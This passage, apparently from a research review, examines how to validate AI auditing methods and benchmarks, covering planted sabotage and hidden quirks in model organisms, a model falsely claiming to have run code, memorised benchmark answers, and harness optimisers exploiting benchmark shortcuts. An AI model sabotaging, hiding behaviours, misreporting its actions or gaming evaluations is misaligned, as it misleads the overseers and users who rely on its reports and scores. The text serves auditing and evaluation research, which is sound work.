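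These success rates measure sensitivity but not precision, because the agent can make nine wrong guesses without lowering its rate. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included null cases in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. With only two null cases, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide what they did.

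### Whether planted behaviours predict natural ones

Success in an auditing game would carry over to natural behaviours only if planting a behaviour made it neither easier nor harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method affects how easily a behaviour can be found. They used seven methods to train small language models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that the versions showed each quirk about equally often, then tried to find the quirks from the models' internal activity.

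The results varied greatly between versions. Mixing the quirk into data from the model's original training often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. Mixing is probably closest to how a natural behaviour arises, so tests that add quirks by the standard methods may overestimate sensitivity.

Planted behaviours can also be too hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that had lost other abilities when the behaviours were planted. One group had learned to answer questions about buying a car with a single "yes" or "no". These models gave no reason when asked to explain a decision, which made them harder to audit. Wang and colleagues also planted three shortcuts in medical models, including one that linked being a woman to a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis. Audits were again more successful when the models had kept more of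 their normal abilities and style. A detector's score on planted behaviours could therefore be higher or lower than its score on natural ones.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their method trains a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small, random share of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it widely with fewer parameters. If $e_p$ is the behaviour's score after training a share $p$ of the parameters, and $e_1$ the score after training all of them, the measure is

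$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

The method separated five models with planted behaviours from matching models without them, although ten kinds of prompt-based attack had failed to do so. It also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on.

Kane and colleagues then tested two natural behaviours that other researchers had already found. One was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to claim that it had run code when it had not. After training 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model. These two behaviours are imperfect controls because safety training may have made them harder for the model to learn, so slow learning doesn't prove that the tendency was absent.

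This is encouraging evidence that one method works on both kinds of behaviour. But the method needs examples of the behaviour, so it can only confirm a suspicion. It also requires access to the model's weights or a suitable fine-tuning service, and Kane and colleagues did not establish its error rates. To find out whether detectors' scores on planted behaviours predict their scores on natural ones, researchers would have to run several detectors on both and compare the rankings.

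Evaluators can also build tests from natural behaviours that they can verify by querying the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a method that describes a model's internal activity in words. Some of its tests use questions where the model follows a misleading hint, or situations where it makes something up. Evaluators can confirm a hint's effect by asking the same question without it. These tests don't always transfer to another model, so evaluators should recheck the behaviour after every update.

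### Testing whether a benchmark score reflects exposure

A language model that has memorised a benchmark's questions can score well without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, look for this by comparing each published question with rewrites that keep its facts, numbers and answer. For question $i$, let $Y_{iO}$ be 1 if the model answers the original correctly and 0 if not, and let $Y_{iFk}$ be the same for rewrite $k$ of $K$. The advantage of the published wording is

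$$D_i = Y_{iO} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_{iFk}$$

A positive average gap could mean that the model was trained on the originals, or that the rewrites are slightly harder. As a negative control, Opoku and Banahene wrote new questions that had never been public. Each has two rewrites and one version that imitates a published question. No model was trained on these questions, so any gap must come from the rewriting or from chance.

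The gap due to rewriting may differ between the two sets of questions, so the researchers allow for a difference of up to $\rho$. If the interval for the benchmark gap is $[L, U]$ and the interval for the control gap is $[L_C, U_C]$, the effect of exposure lies in

$$[\,L - U_C - \rho,\; U - L_C + \rho\,]$$

Suppose the benchmark gap is between 2 and 10 percentage points, the control gap is between −3 and 5, and $\rho$ is 2. The effect of exposure then lies between −5 and 15 points. Scores are clearly higher on the published wording, but we can't attribute the difference to exposure because this range includes zero.

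CleanScore also includes a placebo-label check. After collecting the answers to a private question, the program picks one of its $K+1$ versions at random, $J$, and treats it as the original:

$$D^{\text{pl}}(J) = Y_J - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k \neq J} Y_k$$

If a model gets the first and third of three versions right and the second wrong, the three possible values are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, which average zero. The average over all labels is zero whatever the model answers, so the evaluator can use it to check the scoring code for mistakes but not to learn anything about the model.

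To validate the audit, Opoku and Banahene trained small models under four conditions:

- **Clean control:** unrelated instructions.
- **Related-task control:** arithmetic practice that shares no questions with the test.
- **Exact exposure:** the same practice plus the published wording of half the 120 test questions.
- **Paraphrase exposure:** the same practice plus rewrites of those questions.

They trained ten models per condition, or 40 for each of two model families. They named Qwen2.5-0.5B as the main model before starting. The table gives the change in the published wording's advantage compared with the related-task control, with 95% intervals.

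| Model | Exact exposure | Paraphrase exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (registered) | +0.043 (−0.018 to 0.104) | −0.015 (−0.045 to 0.016) |
| SmolLM2-360M (replication) | +0.020 (0.006 to 0.034) | −0.002 (−0.009 to 0.005) |

The registered model's interval includes zero, so the main test didn't clearly detect exposure that the researchers had planted. The replication detected it despite a smaller effect, because its results varied much less between training runs.

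The researchers then audited five public models on two benchmarks and found no advantage that met their rule for claiming exposure. This is weak evidence against exposure, because in simulations with the same numbers of questions, the rule detected a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on the other.

A more basic limit is that the audit measures only the difference in accuracy between original questions and rewrites, so it misses any gain that carries over to the rewrites. In a further experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained four models on leaked questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Relative to questions that hadn't leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen, so the audit detected only the six-point difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science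 questions, leaking the correct answers raised one model's accuracy by 49 points on the originals and 51 on the rewrites. The audit detected nothing there because the rewrites had kept the answer choices, so the memorised answers still worked.

The mathematics audit requires only the model's written answers. The registered science audit also used the probability of each answer choice, which some services don't provide. The researchers later repeated the science audit using only the letter each model wrote.

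### Answering without the question

A model that picks the right answer from the choices alone isn't necessarily using a shortcut. *BenchMarker* gives an example with four choices: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink. It might instead notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer it correctly.

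BenchMarker tries to separate the two by asking the models to guess the missing question after answering. It flags a shortcut only if the models choose the right answer and a judge decides that the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, this requirement reduced the estimated share of questions with shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the examples they labelled, but the rule can be wrong in both directions. A model might pick the odd one out and still guess the question because the choices make the topic obvious. It might also reason sensibly about the choices but guess a related question that doesn't match. So 6% is probably too low if models often guess the question without using it, and 83% is too high if any of their inferences are legitimate.

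The purpose of the test also matters. Inferring the question from the choices may show real knowledge, but a reading test that models can pass without the text doesn't measure reading. The answers came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so an evaluator auditing another deployed model has to test that model on the choices alone.

### Placebo edits

A language model's answer can change when someone adds a blank line or repeats the question, so text edits need placebos, as image edits do. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed five placebo edits for a benchmark called Syn-Ledger.

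A harness is the program around a language model that controls what it reads and which tools it uses. An automatic optimiser can raise a benchmark score by writing a shortcut into the harness, such as an instruction to search one folder first. Syn-Ledger has 320 arithmetic tasks, each with twelve documents. Only two of the twelve contain the necessary figures, and these tend to have shorter filenames, higher search ranks and three other superficial features that set them apart. In a neutralised version, none of the five features indicates which documents matter.

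| Harness | Accuracy with shortcuts | Accuracy with shortcuts neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| HarnessEvolve, an existing optimiser | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| CHASE, the researchers' optimiser | 87.2% | 38.3% |

HarnessEvolve improved on the original harness by 11.7 points with the shortcuts and by 3.0 without them, so most of its gain depended on them. The original harness fell by 67 points when the features were neutralised, but some of that fall may come from harder searching instead of reliance on a shortcut. Neutralising the features puts one of the two necessary documents lower in the search results or moves its figures further down the file, and the model has only twelve tool calls per task. Comparing gains over the original harness reduces this problem because every harness faces the harder search.

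The five placebo edits change line endings, metadata order, trailing spaces, the order of low-ranked irrelevant documents, and section labels. Zhu and colleagues used them only to check the benchmark's construction, by recalculating every answer and confirming none had changed.

An evaluator could also run the model on the placebo versions. If the placebo edits typically changed accuracy by 4 points, a 5-point fall after neutralising filenames would be weak evidence that the model relies on filenames. These placebos wouldn't account for documents becoming harder to find, though. That would require an edit that adds work without removing the shortcut, such as putting every document one folder deeper.

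### A control prompt for a grading model

Suppose a school district uses a language model to grade essays from 0 to 100. Each submission has a header with the student's name, school, file name and other details. The evaluator can only send submissions and read grades, and doesn't know which detail might affect the grade.

A suitable control is to attach the *same* essay to 200 real headers. This is a negative-control exposure, because the essay no longer carries any information about the student named in the header. A sound model should give all 200 submissions the same grade, apart from random variation. Both conditions for a negative control apply:

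1. **No causal link.** The header must contain nothing that should affect the grade. The evaluator should give every header the same assignment, year group and submission date, since a grader may properly expect more of older students or deduct marks for lateness.
2. **Shared bias structure.** The header must carry the same hidden sources of bias as real submissions. If the evaluator retypes it neatly and leaves out the file name, a model that relies on file names will pass. The instructions to the model and its version must also match those in actual use.

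The evaluator sends each submission five times, in random order, so that a change of version partway through doesn't look like an effect of certain headers. Suppose repeated grades for the same submission have a standard deviation of 3 points. Averages of five grades should then vary by about $3/\sqrt{5} = 1.34$ points if the header has no effect. If the 200 averages actually have a standard deviation of 2.4, the part due to the headers is

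$$\sqrt{2.4^2 - 1.34^2} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}$$

Some of this could come from layout. The evaluator makes 200 placebo versions of one header with different spacing and line breaks, and the same calculation on these gives 0.8 points. Removing the layout effect leaves $\sqrt{2.0^2 - 0.8^2}$, or about 1.8 points, if the real headers' layouts vary about as much as the placebos'.

If the evaluator had set the limit at 1 point beforehand, the model would fail. The failure would show that its grades for this essay depend on something in the header other than layout. It wouldn't show which detail is responsible or whether the effect is equally large for other essays. A nearly perfect essay leaves little room for a higher grade, so the evaluator should repeat the test with weak and average ones.

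In that case, a detector that reports no shortcut in the header has missed one. If the detector reports the school's name, the evaluator can give every header the same school and repeat the test. If the header effect then fell from 2.0 to 1.2 points, the name would explain $1 - 1.2^2/2.0^2$, or 64%, of the variance due to headers. A model that passes could still rely on something in the essay, such as its length, because the control keeps the essay constant.

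An evaluator who can change the model's instructions can also check, without retraining, that the control works. They tell the model to add five points for one school and confirm that the model now fails. A shortcut planted this way is probably easier to find than a natural one. When Szablewski and colleagues planted quirks through instructions, the quirks appeared in up to 12.5% of replies where they didn't belong, compared with at most 1% for quirks they trained in directly.
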